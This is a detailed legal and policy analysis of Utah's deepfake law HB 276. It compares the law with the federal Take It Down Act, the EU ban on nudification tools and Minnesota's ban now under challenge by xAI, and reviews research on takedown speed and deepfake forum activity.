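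According to Semblen's summary, the bill would cover anyone who knowingly made or shared a fake, asked for and received one, or kept one intending to share it. The defendant must have known that the person shown did not consent, or recklessly ignored that possibility. This would close the main gap in Utah's laws on fakes of adults, because the student could sue her classmate even if he had only made the picture. Labeling the picture as fake would not protect him.

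She could claim $150,000 without proving how much she had lost, or $250,000 if the fake was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She could instead seek actual damages, including the defendant's profits. She would have 10 years to sue from the day she discovered the picture or turned 18, whichever was later. The court could let her use a pseudonym. State laws that protect victims at least as well would remain in force.

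Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on 17 November to urge the House to vote on the bill, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). OpenAI also supports the bill. Semblen found eight members of Congress on record in favor and none against, but it doesn't count votes as statements of support, so its tally is weak evidence of how the House would vote.

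Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, objected to an earlier version of the bill in 2024 because platforms that made good-faith efforts to remove deepfakes might face many lawsuits. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a policy group that supports the current bill, argues that it targets the people who make and spread the images, not platforms. The bill's requirement of knowledge or recklessness should protect a platform that has no reason to suspect a particular picture, but it gives less protection to one that leaves the picture up after receiving a credible report.

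The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after House Bill 276 takes effect. If the U.S. House doesn't pass the federal bill by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it and get it through the Senate again.

### The EU's ban on nudification tools

The European Union has gone further than Utah in restricting the tools used to make sexual deepfakes. It added a ban to the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, that took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Nobody may sell, put into service or use an AI system that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A second ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

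The rules also affect general-purpose generators. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that companies may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against this material, such as abuse detection. Utah's safe harbor similarly protects companies with reasonable safeguards. But Utah's law applies only when a service supplies an unlawful picture, and the EU can act against an unsafe system before anyone identifies a victim.

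The EU ban also covers some tools that Utah's consent rule misses. Utah's rule does not treat an app that runs entirely on the customer's phone as a generation service, but a company that sells such an app in the EU is still placing an AI system on the market. But the AI Act generally does not regulate people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a European student in the classmate's position would usually fall under national criminal law instead.

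The maximum fine is €35 million, or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million. Utah has no comparable fine for breaking its consent rule. A European regulator can act even if no victim is willing to sue, but the fine does not compensate victims.

*EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported on 3 December, a day after the ban took effect, that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge the policy, but a ban doesn't block a website by itself, and a small operator outside Europe may not pay a fine. Pressure on larger companies may work better. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission has begun questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how these apps reach users through their platforms. Those companies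 can remove an app or reject its advertisements without first finding the person who runs it.

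## Whether the law can stand under federal law and the Constitution

Utah's law must comply with Section 230 and the First Amendment, which the EU could ignore in banning nudification tools. Of the law's two main rules on deepfakes, the right to sue a platform may conflict with Section 230. The other, a consent rule for image generators, probably avoids that conflict, but companies can challenge it as a restriction on speech.

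### Suing a platform over a user's post

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. It also blocks lawsuits under any state law inconsistent with that rule. If the Logan student sues a social network for ignoring her report, the network will argue that she is trying to hold it liable as the publisher of a picture that a stranger posted.

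The network's best precedent is *Zeran v. America Online*, a 1997 decision by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. After the Oklahoma City bombing, an unknown AOL user advertised T-shirts that joked about the attack and told buyers to phone Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Callers abused and threatened him. Zeran complained to AOL, but more advertisements appeared, and he sued the company for acting too slowly. He argued that Section 230 protects publishers but not distributors, such as a bookseller who knows that a book is defamatory and keeps selling it. The court disagreed, holding that deciding whether to remove a post is a publisher's job even after someone complains. It also warned that liability after notice would push services to delete whatever anyone objected to.

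Utah's platform rule creates that kind of liability. The Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning to intimate images in *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), in which a man had posted nude pictures of his former girlfriend. The court held that Section 230 barred her claim that Yahoo had negligently failed to remove them, but it let her pursue a claim that Yahoo had broken an employee's promise to take them down.

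Neither decision binds a court in Utah. Federal judges there follow the Tenth Circuit, which cited *Zeran* in 2000 when it protected AOL from a claim over inaccurate stock prices that outside companies had supplied. But in *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), the Tenth Circuit refused to protect a website that sold private phone records, because the site had paid researchers to obtain them and so had helped develop the unlawful content. Under that reasoning, a forum that asks its members to make fakes of named women may lose the protection, while an ordinary social network that hosts a stranger's picture looks more like AOL.

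A 2025 Ninth Circuit ruling gives victims a narrower way to sue. In *Doe v. Twitter*, two young men sued over a sexual video that someone had coerced from them at 13. The court did not let them sue Twitter for failing to remove the video, but it did let them sue over the company's delay in reporting it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and over a reporting system that allegedly made such material too hard to report. A Utah plaintiff could make the same argument about reporting systems against a platform with no usable reporting form. But House Bill 276 also requires her to show that the platform received notice, so she would need to have reached it some other way.

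The student's strongest reply is that a state lawsuit enforcing the 48-hour duty can't be inconsistent with federal policy, because Congress imposed that duty in 2025. She could cite *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), in which the U.S. Supreme Court let patients seek damages under state rules that matched federal requirements for medical devices. The network would answer that *Medtronic* concerned a different statute, and that Congress gave enforcement of the removal duty to the FTC, created no private right to sue, and left Section 230's bar on inconsistent state claims unchanged.

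She could also argue that *Zeran* was wrong about distributors, as Justice Clarence Thomas suggested in 2020, or that the network is liable for its own failure to follow a procedure rather than for the stranger's post. The second argument is difficult because the procedure requires the network to remove the post. Lower courts have mostly followed *Zeran* for almost 30 years, and the network would probably win.

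The Section 230 disclaimer in section 13-72b-306 may have made the student's position worse. If a judge agrees with *Zeran*, the disclaimer could defeat her claim under Utah's own law, before the judge decides whether federal law overrides that law. She could reply that the legislature wouldn't have created a right to sue and then removed it three sections later. That is a sensible reading of the state act, but her claim would still fail if Section 230 forbids it.

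If a plaintiff loses because of Section 230, the act doesn't make her pay the platform's legal fees, so she would pay less than if she lost on the safe harbor.

### Whether a generator can use the same shield

Section 230 protects a service from liability only for information that "another" provider supplied. A company counts as a provider of information if it is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. The Provo teacher's neighbor uploaded her staff photograph and made the request, but the generator added the naked body, which is the unlawful part. On a natural reading, the company is at least partly responsible for creating the picture.

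Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 as members of Congress, have both said that it doesn't cover generative AI. At a hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested that it doesn't protect content an AI system generates. Those remarks don't bind a court. A company would argue that it offers a neutral tool and that the user decides what to make, as with a word processor. That comparison is weak for a nudify site, which exists to produce the unlawful part of the picture, and somewhat stronger for a general-purpose generator whose filter a user has evaded.

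xAI's own litigation gives some indication of how lawyers see the issue. Its sister company X invoked Section 230 when it challenged a Minnesota law on election deepfakes in 2025, according to The Star's *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns* (2025). When xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on nudification tools a year later, it relied on the First Amendment. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists no claim under Section 230. xAI may have had tactical reasons to leave it out, so this is only modest evidence that the company doubted it would work.

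Other cases against xAI may produce a clearer answer. *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes a California class action by five children and lawsuits by two Arkansas families over sexual images of minors that people allegedly made with Grok.

### How courts have treated laws on intimate images

Even if its Section 230 defense failed, the company behind an image generator could still argue that Utah is restricting speech. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its content. The state must show that it has a compelling interest and has chosen the least restrictive effective way to pursue it. Intermediate scrutiny, the usual test for laws not aimed at content, requires only a substantial interest and a rule that doesn't burden much more speech than necessary.

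Several state supreme courts have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images. Vermont's did so under strict scrutiny in *State v. VanBuren* (2019). The defendant had posted nude pictures that another woman had sent to a man through Facebook. The court declined to exclude such pictures from First Amendment protection, but upheld the law because it covered a narrow class of private images and required intent. The defendant still won because prosecutors had not shown that the woman could reasonably expect the man to keep her pictures private.

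In *People v. Austin* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a law that did not require intent to harm. Bethany Austin had sent friends and relatives nude pictures of a woman who was having an affair with her fiancé. The court treated the law as a protection of privacy and applied intermediate scrutiny.

Minnesota's Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny in *State v. Casillas* (2020) and also upheld its state's law. *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (Masnick, 2026) quotes the court's reasons: the law defined the pictures precisely, applied only to intentional sharing without consent, covered only private speech, and had seven exemptions for uses such as medicine, journalism and science.

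Those cases concern real pictures, and the privacy argument applies less well to fakes. A deepfake of the Logan student shows an invented body, so it reveals nothing about her that she had kept private. Utah can argue that a realistic fake takes away her control over her sexual image and makes people believe something false. The Eighth Circuit accepted a related argument in 2014, when it upheld the conviction of a man who had pasted a girl's face onto a picture of adults having sex. It applied strict scrutiny and found that the law protected the girl from serious harm, although nobody had abused her to make the picture. But courts give states more room to protect children, and most of the people House Bill 276 covers are adults.

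Utah's consent rule has some of the features that helped Minnesota's law survive in *Casillas*. Utah's rule uses a precise definition, covers only realistic images, and allows them when the person shown agrees. But it has no exemption for journalism, art or political satire, and it applies to public figures as well as private people.

A company challenging the law would probably focus on satire. In July 2025 the television series *South Park* showed a deepfake of President Trump walking naked through a desert. The scene was too absurd for most viewers to mistake for real footage, so Utah's definition might not cover it. A less absurd version could meet the definition, and a generation service could not lawfully supply it without Trump's consent. The criminal part of the Take It Down Act avoids this problem for images of adults by excluding matters of public concern. Utah copied the federal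 definitions but not that exclusion.

The consent rule also applies to a company that did not know a picture was unlawful. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. The Court reasoned that booksellers would sell only books they had read, which would keep lawful books from the public. A cautious AI company might similarly block far more pictures than the law requires. Utah's law is easier to defend than California's because it imposes civil liability instead of criminal punishment, and because its safe harbor can excuse a company that took reasonable precautions, although the company must prove that it qualifies.

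### The objection to fast removal

The platform rule requires knowledge, so *Smith* is less of a problem there, but critics object that the short deadline and the lack of an appeal encourage platforms to remove lawful posts. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* adds that the Take It Down Act sets no penalty for reports made in bad faith. It warns that hostile users might report lawful posts, especially those by adult performers and gay and transgender people.

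However common false reports are, the legal risk to platforms differs under the two laws. The FTC can penalize a platform for mishandling a valid request, while a plaintiff in Utah can win only if the picture was an unlawful fake. The state lawsuit therefore penalizes less lawful speech than the federal rule does, although a platform may still have to pay to defend itself. The difference will seldom affect what a platform removes, since it has to obey both laws.

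Techdirt also doubts whether Congress can require platforms to look for duplicates. Federal law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they know about, but does not require them to search for it. The usual concern with requiring a search is the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. If the government orders a company to search users' files, a defendant may argue that the company acted as the government's agent and that a criminal court should exclude the evidence. That would be a serious problem for prosecutors, but it has little bearing on a civil suit by the student.

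If a court struck down the federal removal procedure as a violation of free speech, Utah's platform rule would probably fail too, because the state act requires platforms to follow that procedure.

### Minnesota's ban and xAI's lawsuit

The first major test of a state law on nudification tools comes from Minnesota. Its legislature passed a ban in spring 2026 by 132 votes to 1 in the House and 65 to 0 in the Senate, and Governor Tim Walz signed it on 7 May. Three women had told a House committee that a man they trusted had made sexual deepfakes of them. One, Jessica Guistolise, said he had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account and targeted more than 80 other women. Another, Megan Hurley, missed two months of work and went into debt.

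Minnesota's ban took effect on 1 August. Anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service "must not allow a user to access, download or use" it to nudify a picture, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *New law bans access to nudification technology*. Nudifying means altering or generating an image so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to the person depicted.

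Minnesota defines intimate parts as the "primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast", which is much wider than Utah's list. The ban also covers advertising for these tools. According to *Act Summary* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), it exempts tools that require substantial technological or artistic skill to use. A person depicted can sue, and the attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each violation, so a generator that let through 1,000 unlawful pictures could lead to penalties of up to $500 million.

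xAI sued Attorney General Keith Ellison on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect. It argued that the law restricts speech because of its content and covers far too much. Its examples included realistic pictures of shirtless men, people in swimwear, and two well-known politicians as sumo wrestlers. Another was an AI image posted by Trump that shows the president and members of the cabinet in the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool, according to News From The States. xAI also objected that the ban applies even when the person depicted consents, has no exception for satire, journalism or medicine, and punishes companies that have tried to prevent abuse. It said that Minnesota could rely on existing laws against people who share these images.

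The state first responded that xAI had no right to bring the case because its rules already forbid users to nudify real people, so its interests conflict with those of users who want to. That argument is fair for explicit fakes but less convincing for images of shirtless politicians, which xAI presumably wants to let its customers make.

Minnesota then argued that the ban regulates a tool rather than speech. It compared nudification software to a lock pick, which nobody buys to express an idea. It also noted that xAI described Grok's output in its complaint as images "that users create", and argued that the company is therefore not speaking. This creates a conflict for AI companies, because they benefit under Section 230 from saying that the user made the image, but would have a stronger First Amendment claim if the image were their own speech.

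The ban still looks like a rule about content, which weakens the state's argument, because a court has to look at the picture to know whether the company broke the law. The same editing tool can lawfully remove a coat and unlawfully remove a shirt. Minnesota replied that the ban targets the harm rather than any message, and cited cases in which courts upheld restrictions on nude dancing for similar reasons.

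Minnesota partly conceded xAI's description of how broad the ban is. It acknowledged that the law applies when a tool takes a photograph of a fully dressed person and puts him in a Speedo, and argued that people should choose how much of their bodies others see. It also said that someone who wants a nude picture of a consenting partner can take one with a camera, and that a satirist can use Photoshop to make a picture of a shirtless politician. Those alternatives exist, but they are of little use to someone who can't edit pictures well. A state also needs a strong reason to forbid an image that the person shown wants made.

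Minnesota's best argument is that laws on sharing apply only after someone has made the picture, while the injury begins when the tool creates it. The state cited xAI's own figures for 2026, which include 50,000 suspended accounts, more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and 244 arrests. Those numbers suggest that existing laws have not stopped people from trying, but they do not show how many attempts succeeded or that a narrower ban would have worked less well.

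Minnesota cited *Casillas* for the claim that nonconsensual sexual images have no constitutional protection. But as Masnick notes, the court in that case declined to create such a category and upheld the law only because it was narrow. He argues that Minnesota's new law lacks the limits on consent and intent that led the court to uphold the earlier one. It does lack both, although a law that targets companies may not need the same intent rule as one that sends individuals to jail.

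### Where the Minnesota case stands

The courts have not yet decided whether Minnesota's ban is constitutional. Judge Donovan Frank refused an emergency order on 31 July, and on 4 September he declined to block the law while the case continued. In his view, a company that "genuinely feared irreparable harm" would have sued sooner, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He also found that the public interest strongly favored the state. According to AI Challenge Watch, he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the First Amendment. By then, xAI had changed Grok's image tools for Minnesota users, according to eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*.

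xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). There was no sign of a further ruling by early December.

Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the appeals court's order was a single sentence without reasons. Judges normally consider an appeal's chance of success before they grant a pause, so the order is a good sign for xAI, but it is unclear which of the company's arguments persuaded them. It is also unclear how far the order reaches. Press reports describe the whole law as on hold, but xAI had asked the lower court to stop enforcement only against itself. If the appeals court granted no more than that, Minnesota can still enforce the law against other nudify services.

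### Why Utah's rule is easier to defend

The table compares Minnesota's ban with Utah's consent rule for generators.

| | Utah | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts | Uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple, and sexual conduct | Genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks or breast, sometimes even in swimwear |
| Must the picture look real? | Yes | Yes |
| Allowed with consent? | Yes | No |
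| Tools covered | Services that process requests on the operator's computers | Websites, apps and software, including downloads |
| Exception for skilled human work | None | Yes |
| Protection for companies with good safeguards | Safe harbor | None |
| Ban on advertising | No, but it can cost a company the safe harbor | Yes |
| Who can enforce it | The person depicted | The person depicted and the attorney general |
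| Possible cost to the company | Damages and legal fees | Damages and a civil penalty of up to $500,000 per violation |

xAI's most effective examples do not work against Utah. Its law does not cover a shirtless president, because male nipples are not on the federal list, and it usually does not cover swimwear. The sumo wrestlers would expose their buttocks, which are not on the list either. A service can also make explicit pictures of people who agree. A company would have to base its challenge on a smaller set of lawful images, such as realistic nude satire.

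In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court required anyone challenging a whole law to show that its unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its constitutional ones. Nearly every picture that Utah's consent rule forbids is a realistic sexual fake of someone who did not agree to it. A company would therefore struggle to get the whole rule struck down, though it might persuade a judge not to apply the rule to a particular satirical picture.

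Minnesota wrote in its defense that a tool disseminates a nudified image as soon as it delivers the image to the user who requested it. Utah put the same idea into its definition of "distribute". That definition helps connect the consent rule to cases such as *Casillas*, which upheld limits on sharing. An opponent could answer that giving a picture to the one person who requested it is very different from posting it online. Courts have not settled the issue, and the Eighth Circuit may address it first. Its decision would not bind courts in Utah, but they would probably read it closely.

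The provenance rules raise a separate free-speech issue because they require companies to disclose information. Courts are usually more lenient when a state requires a business to disclose plain facts about its product. The time a file was made and the name of the company that made it are such facts, so the rules should survive unless a company can show that complying is unduly burdensome.

### The executive order and Congress

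President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, a month before Defay introduced House Bill 276. In it, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considers onerous. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that have them. Governor Cox had argued that protecting children from AI is the states' job, Utah News Dispatch reported.

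An executive order can't override a state statute. That requires an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. The order asks White House advisers to draft a law for Congress and says that the draft should not override state protections for children. This exception does not stop the task force from suing over state child-safety laws, and it would cover only part of House Bill 276, which also protects adults.

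The administration has shown it will oppose a state law in court. Colorado's law on AI systems was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. In April a federal judge temporarily blocked the state from enforcing it in a case brought by xAI, and the Justice Department had criticized the law, according to NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado's New AI Law* (2026). Colorado's law is much broader than Utah's deepfake rules, and the White House's opposition to House Bill 286 did not extend to House Bill 276. If the task force did challenge Utah's law, the provenance rules would be the more likely target, because the order specifically criticizes state laws that force AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

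The Take It Down Act is unlikely to override the Utah law by itself, and the conflict with Section 230 is much more serious. The act has no general ban on state laws about the same images, and a platform can easily obey both statutes. A platform could argue that private lawsuits interfere with the FTC's role, because the act requires platforms to "reasonably comply" and a Utah jury might be stricter than the agency. The Utah law's statement that it does not expand the federal requirements is a good answer to that argument.

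Congress could still override state AI laws directly, though in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on them from a budget bill. Any preemption bill now pending will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, but supporters can introduce it again. The effect on Utah would depend on which state laws the bill exempted from preemption. An exemption limited to protecting children would leave the Provo teacher unprotected. An exemption for laws on nonconsensual intimate imagery would preserve HB 276's deepfake provisions but not its provenance provisions.

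### How a challenge could reach a court

Utah's earlier internet laws have had mixed results in court. In September 2024 a federal judge blocked the Utah Minor Protection in Social Media Act, which required social networks to check users' ages and restrict minors' accounts. The judge found that it probably violated the First Amendment. Two months earlier, the same judge had rejected a Section 230 challenge to the act's limits on autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications, because a company could comply without changing what users posted. But complying with House Bill 276's removal rule would require a platform to remove users' posts.

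A second case, decided by the Tenth Circuit in 2024, matters more for how companies can challenge the deepfake rules. It concerned a 2023 Utah law that lets people sue pornography sites that fail to check visitors' ages. The Free Speech Coalition, which represents the adult industry, sued the attorney general and another state official to have the law struck down. The court held that the group could not sue them because neither official enforced the law. House Bill 276 also leaves its deepfake half to private lawsuits, so a company would face the same obstacle. xAI could sue Minnesota's attorney general because he enforces the Minnesota ban, but no Utah official has that role for the deepfake rules.

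A company will therefore probably have to wait until someone sues it, and then raise Section 230 or the First Amendment as a defense. That keeps the law in force longer, but it is hard on the first plaintiffs. The Logan student could spend years arguing over whether the statute is constitutional before a court considered what the network did with her report. Utah's attorney general could ask to defend the statute, but would not represent her.

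Companies can more easily challenge the provenance rules, because the Division of Consumer Protection enforces them and a company can sue the officials in charge. Pornhub has already brought a suit of this kind against the Department of Commerce, which includes the division. In September 2026, the department agreed to wait for a judge's ruling before enforcing a law on age checks and the use of VPNs to avoid them (Winslow, 2026, *Utah won't enforce VPN law pending judge's ruling in Pornhub lawsuit*).

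If a court strikes down one part of the deepfake act, Section 13-72b-401 requires courts to enforce the parts that remain valid. A victory for platforms under Section 230 would therefore leave the consent rule for generators in place.

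## What the evidence says about takedown rules

Even if Utah's platform rule survives in court, it will help victims only if platforms obey it. Most research on removal predates the new federal 48-hour duty that the rule copies. Earlier studies measured how companies respond to removal requests with and without legal force, and what happened on deepfake forums after Congress acted.

### A test of two reporting forms

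Before Congress passed the Take It Down Act, Li, Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment on X, described in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024). They used AI to make nude pictures of five women who do not exist, and ran facial-recognition and reverse-image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts, for a total of 50 posts. They then posed as the women and asked X to remove the pictures.

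The researchers reported 25 of the posts through X's form for nonconsensual nudity and the other 25 as copyright violations under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that exposes online services to lawsuits if they ignore valid copyright complaints. X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours, in about 20 hours on average. It removed none of the pictures reported as nonconsensual nudity in three weeks. X also temporarily suspended all five accounts in the copyright group. It did nothing to the other five, although its rules required it to permanently suspend anyone who originally posted such pictures.

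Both groups contained the same pictures, so the pictures can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that X risked expensive lawsuits by ignoring copyright notices and risked very little by ignoring its own nudity policy. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) reports Li's conclusion that legal pressure works and platform goodwill doesn't.

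The experiment shows that X can process a report in about a day, so a 48-hour deadline is realistic for a company of its size. It doesn't show that X will treat a Take It Down request like a copyright notice. A copyright owner can sue, while the federal removal duty relies on the FTC for enforcement. Utah's law is closer to copyright because it lets the person depicted sue, but it doesn't provide the fixed damages that copyright owners can sometimes claim.

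The 25 removals may reflect only five decisions, because X removed all the reported copies of each woman's picture within minutes of each other. The posts also averaged about eight views in three weeks, and X might respond differently to a picture that thousands of people had seen.

In a trial run, the researchers sent X a copyright notice about one of two identical posts. X left the second post up, even when the same account had published both. The Take It Down Act should change this result because it now requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

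### Copyright notices to smaller sites

Real copyright notices about intimate images have worked much less well. In *A Law of One's Own*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied more than 54,000 notices from Lumen, an archive of takedown notices at Harvard. The notices listed over 85 million web addresses. The researchers checked daily whether the pages in a recent group of notices were still online. The median page took more than 45 days to disappear, and only 5.39 percent of pages were gone within 48 hours. Google was faster. It removed more than half of the addresses from its search results within 48 hours when a complaint concerned private pictures rather than a performer's paid work.

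X took a day to remove images, compared with more than six weeks for other sites under the same law. One reason is that people reported small websites more often than large platforms for hosting private pictures. Many sites also operate outside the United States, where, as Li and colleagues note, an American copyright claim has little effect.

The 45-day figure is approximate because Lumen mostly records notices to large companies such as Google. Some site owners may never have received a complaint. But victims often write to the site first and to Google only when that fails, and in those cases the true delay was longer than the measured one.

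The Take It Down Act covers small sites as well as large ones, but a foreign site that ignores American copyright law will probably ignore this act too. When a site does respond, the act serves victims better than a copyright notice. A copyright notice works only for the picture's owner, usually the person who took it, and the platform may pass the sender's name and address to whoever posted the picture. Someone in a deepfake seldom owns the picture, and a Take It Down request doesn't require her to own it.

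### Deepfake forums after Congress acted

A law could also deter people from posting deepfakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for that effect after two events in spring 2025. On 28 April the U.S. House passed the Take It Down Act, which made it almost certain to become law. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest deepfake forums, shut down after losing what it called a "critical service provider".

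The researchers counted posts on three other websites over 48 weeks, ending on 30 September 2025. One was 4chan, an anonymous message board. They called the other two Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

The researchers used a method called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the two events. Each website has many sections for ordinary pornography, which the law should not have affected. The researchers found the weighted mix of those sections whose weekly activity best matched the deepfake section's activity before 28 April, then used the same mix's activity after that date as a forecast for the deepfake section. If the forecast for a week was 1,000 posts and users made 1,700, the estimated effect would be 700 extra posts.

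To rule out chance, they also repeated the analysis for each ordinary section, as if the law had targeted it, and ranked every section by how sharply it departed from its forecast. The table shows the results.

| Section | What they counted | Average weekly difference from forecast | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
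| Website A, deepfakes | New contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | New contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |

Activity rose clearly in five of the seven comparisons and did not change significantly in the other two. The extra posts equaled about half of the section's average weekly total over the study on Website A, about a third on 4chan, and a little over a tenth on Website B. The 4chan result is the weakest statistically, because a section has a one-in-ten chance of ranking first out of ten by luck.

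Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the text of 1,000 opening posts on 4chan and found that 86.1 percent asked other users to make a deepfake. The posters often described the target as a girlfriend, wife, coworker or classmate.

Former MrDeepfakes users presumably account for some of the growth, but probably not most of it. That forum averaged roughly 130 posts a week over about seven years (48,734 in total), and Website A alone gained more than five times as many. The comparison is rough, since a post can contain one video or many pictures and MrDeepfakes may have been busier near the end.

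The study is good evidence that activity didn't fall, but weaker evidence that the law or the closure made it rise. AI image tools were improving and spreading in 2025, which would have raised activity in the deepfake sections but not in the ordinary ones used for the forecast. The rise on Website A also began in mid-March, before the House vote and around a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. On Website B, the "AI-generated" label can cover pictures of people who don't exist.

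The researchers observed how people reacted to a vote, a new federal crime and the loss of one forum. The study did not test the 48-hour rule, because platforms had no federal removal duty until 19 May 2026, almost eight months after the data end. Many of those people seem to have felt safe. Medeiros and colleagues analyzed 4chan and Reddit posts from June to November 2025 and found that many users knew about the laws but weren't concerned about them.

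The removal duty would probably affect the three websites differently. Website A offers no formal way to request removal and, as far as the researchers could tell, ignores copyright notices. Website B generally seems to comply with requests and keeps a list of more than 700 sites, models and publishers whose material it has agreed not to host. 4chan explains how to send a Take It Down request, but its posts disappear within days anyway, often before anyone could act on a report. Other websites archive its threads, so a victim may need to contact those sites instead.

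### Hosting, payments, search and app stores

A removal request deals with a picture only after someone has posted it. Ding and colleagues identify 11 kinds of technology that help people make, spread or profit from these pictures. They compare current efforts to whack-a-mole, because a new picture, app or site soon replaces each one that is removed. When Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018, many members moved to MrDeepfakes. Several kinds of companies could act earlier or on a larger scale than a platform that answers individual reports.

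**Hosting.** One supplier's decision closed the entire MrDeepfakes forum, but activity elsewhere kept growing.

Websites that host AI models may be a better target. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of particular people, most of them on the site Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Of more than 2,000 models that the researchers examined closely, 96 percent targeted women. Civitai has since adopted a policy on the likenesses of real people, which Medeiros and colleagues cite as evidence that hosts can act effectively.

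Determined users can get around such a policy. Medeiros and colleagues found 4chan users sharing 156 add-on files for making images of 141 female celebrities, and described how people move such material to temporary file-sharing services and private messaging apps. But newcomers need help to use it. Users who wrote guides and answered technical questions were linked to 56.3 percent of the cases in which a newcomer began making deepfakes. Removing those guides might prevent more abuse than removing the same number of pictures, although this link doesn't prove that the newcomers would otherwise have given up.

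**Payments.** Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro doubt that cutting off payments would do much. When card processors withdrew from Civitai, the site turned to cryptocurrency, and many people on the forums make deepfakes for free. Their doubts are more convincing for forums than for nudify apps, which sell to customers with no technical skill. Some of those customers would probably give up if they had to buy cryptocurrency first.

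*Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) cites a 2025 study that searched Google, Yahoo and Bing for terms such as "nudify" and "undress app". Every search led to at least one tool for making explicit deepfake images within the first 20 results. The paper also cites a 2026 search of the Apple and Google app stores by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group. The nudify apps the group found had 483 million downloads and more than $122 million in lifetime revenue, although both companies prohibit such apps. Some people may have downloaded them for other purposes, so the download count probably overstates the number of abusers.

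App stores and search engines look like the best places to reduce casual abuse. A student who wants a fake nude of a classmate needs a tool that is easy to find, and a few large companies subject to American law control most access to such tools. Restrictions there would have little effect on experienced 4chan users who run their own models.

### The work left to victims

Someone who wants a picture removed first has to find it. Celebrities can pay others to search, but *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI-made sexual images on 4chan, found that they are now a minority of the targets there. Of the people shown, 55.78 percent were not celebrities, and the share was higher in videos.

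Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025), in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, interviewed 13 American adults between April and August 2025 about reporting intimate images of themselves, both real and fake. One participant's nude photographs had been stolen in a Snapchat breach and appeared on other websites beside identifying information. This person no longer had copies, so they had to find the pictures online and submit screenshots to get them removed. They did this five more times, because reports failed or someone uploaded the pictures again.

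Other participants struggled with the forms. A thief had used one person's erotic photographs to impersonate them on Instagram and solicit sex from their followers. The participant had to choose between impersonation, harassment and sexual content on the form, though all three applied. Another participant had repeatedly blocked and unblocked a man who was threatening her on Reddit, which prevented her from reporting him. On Discord, deleting his messages to avoid seeing them also destroyed the evidence she needed for a report.

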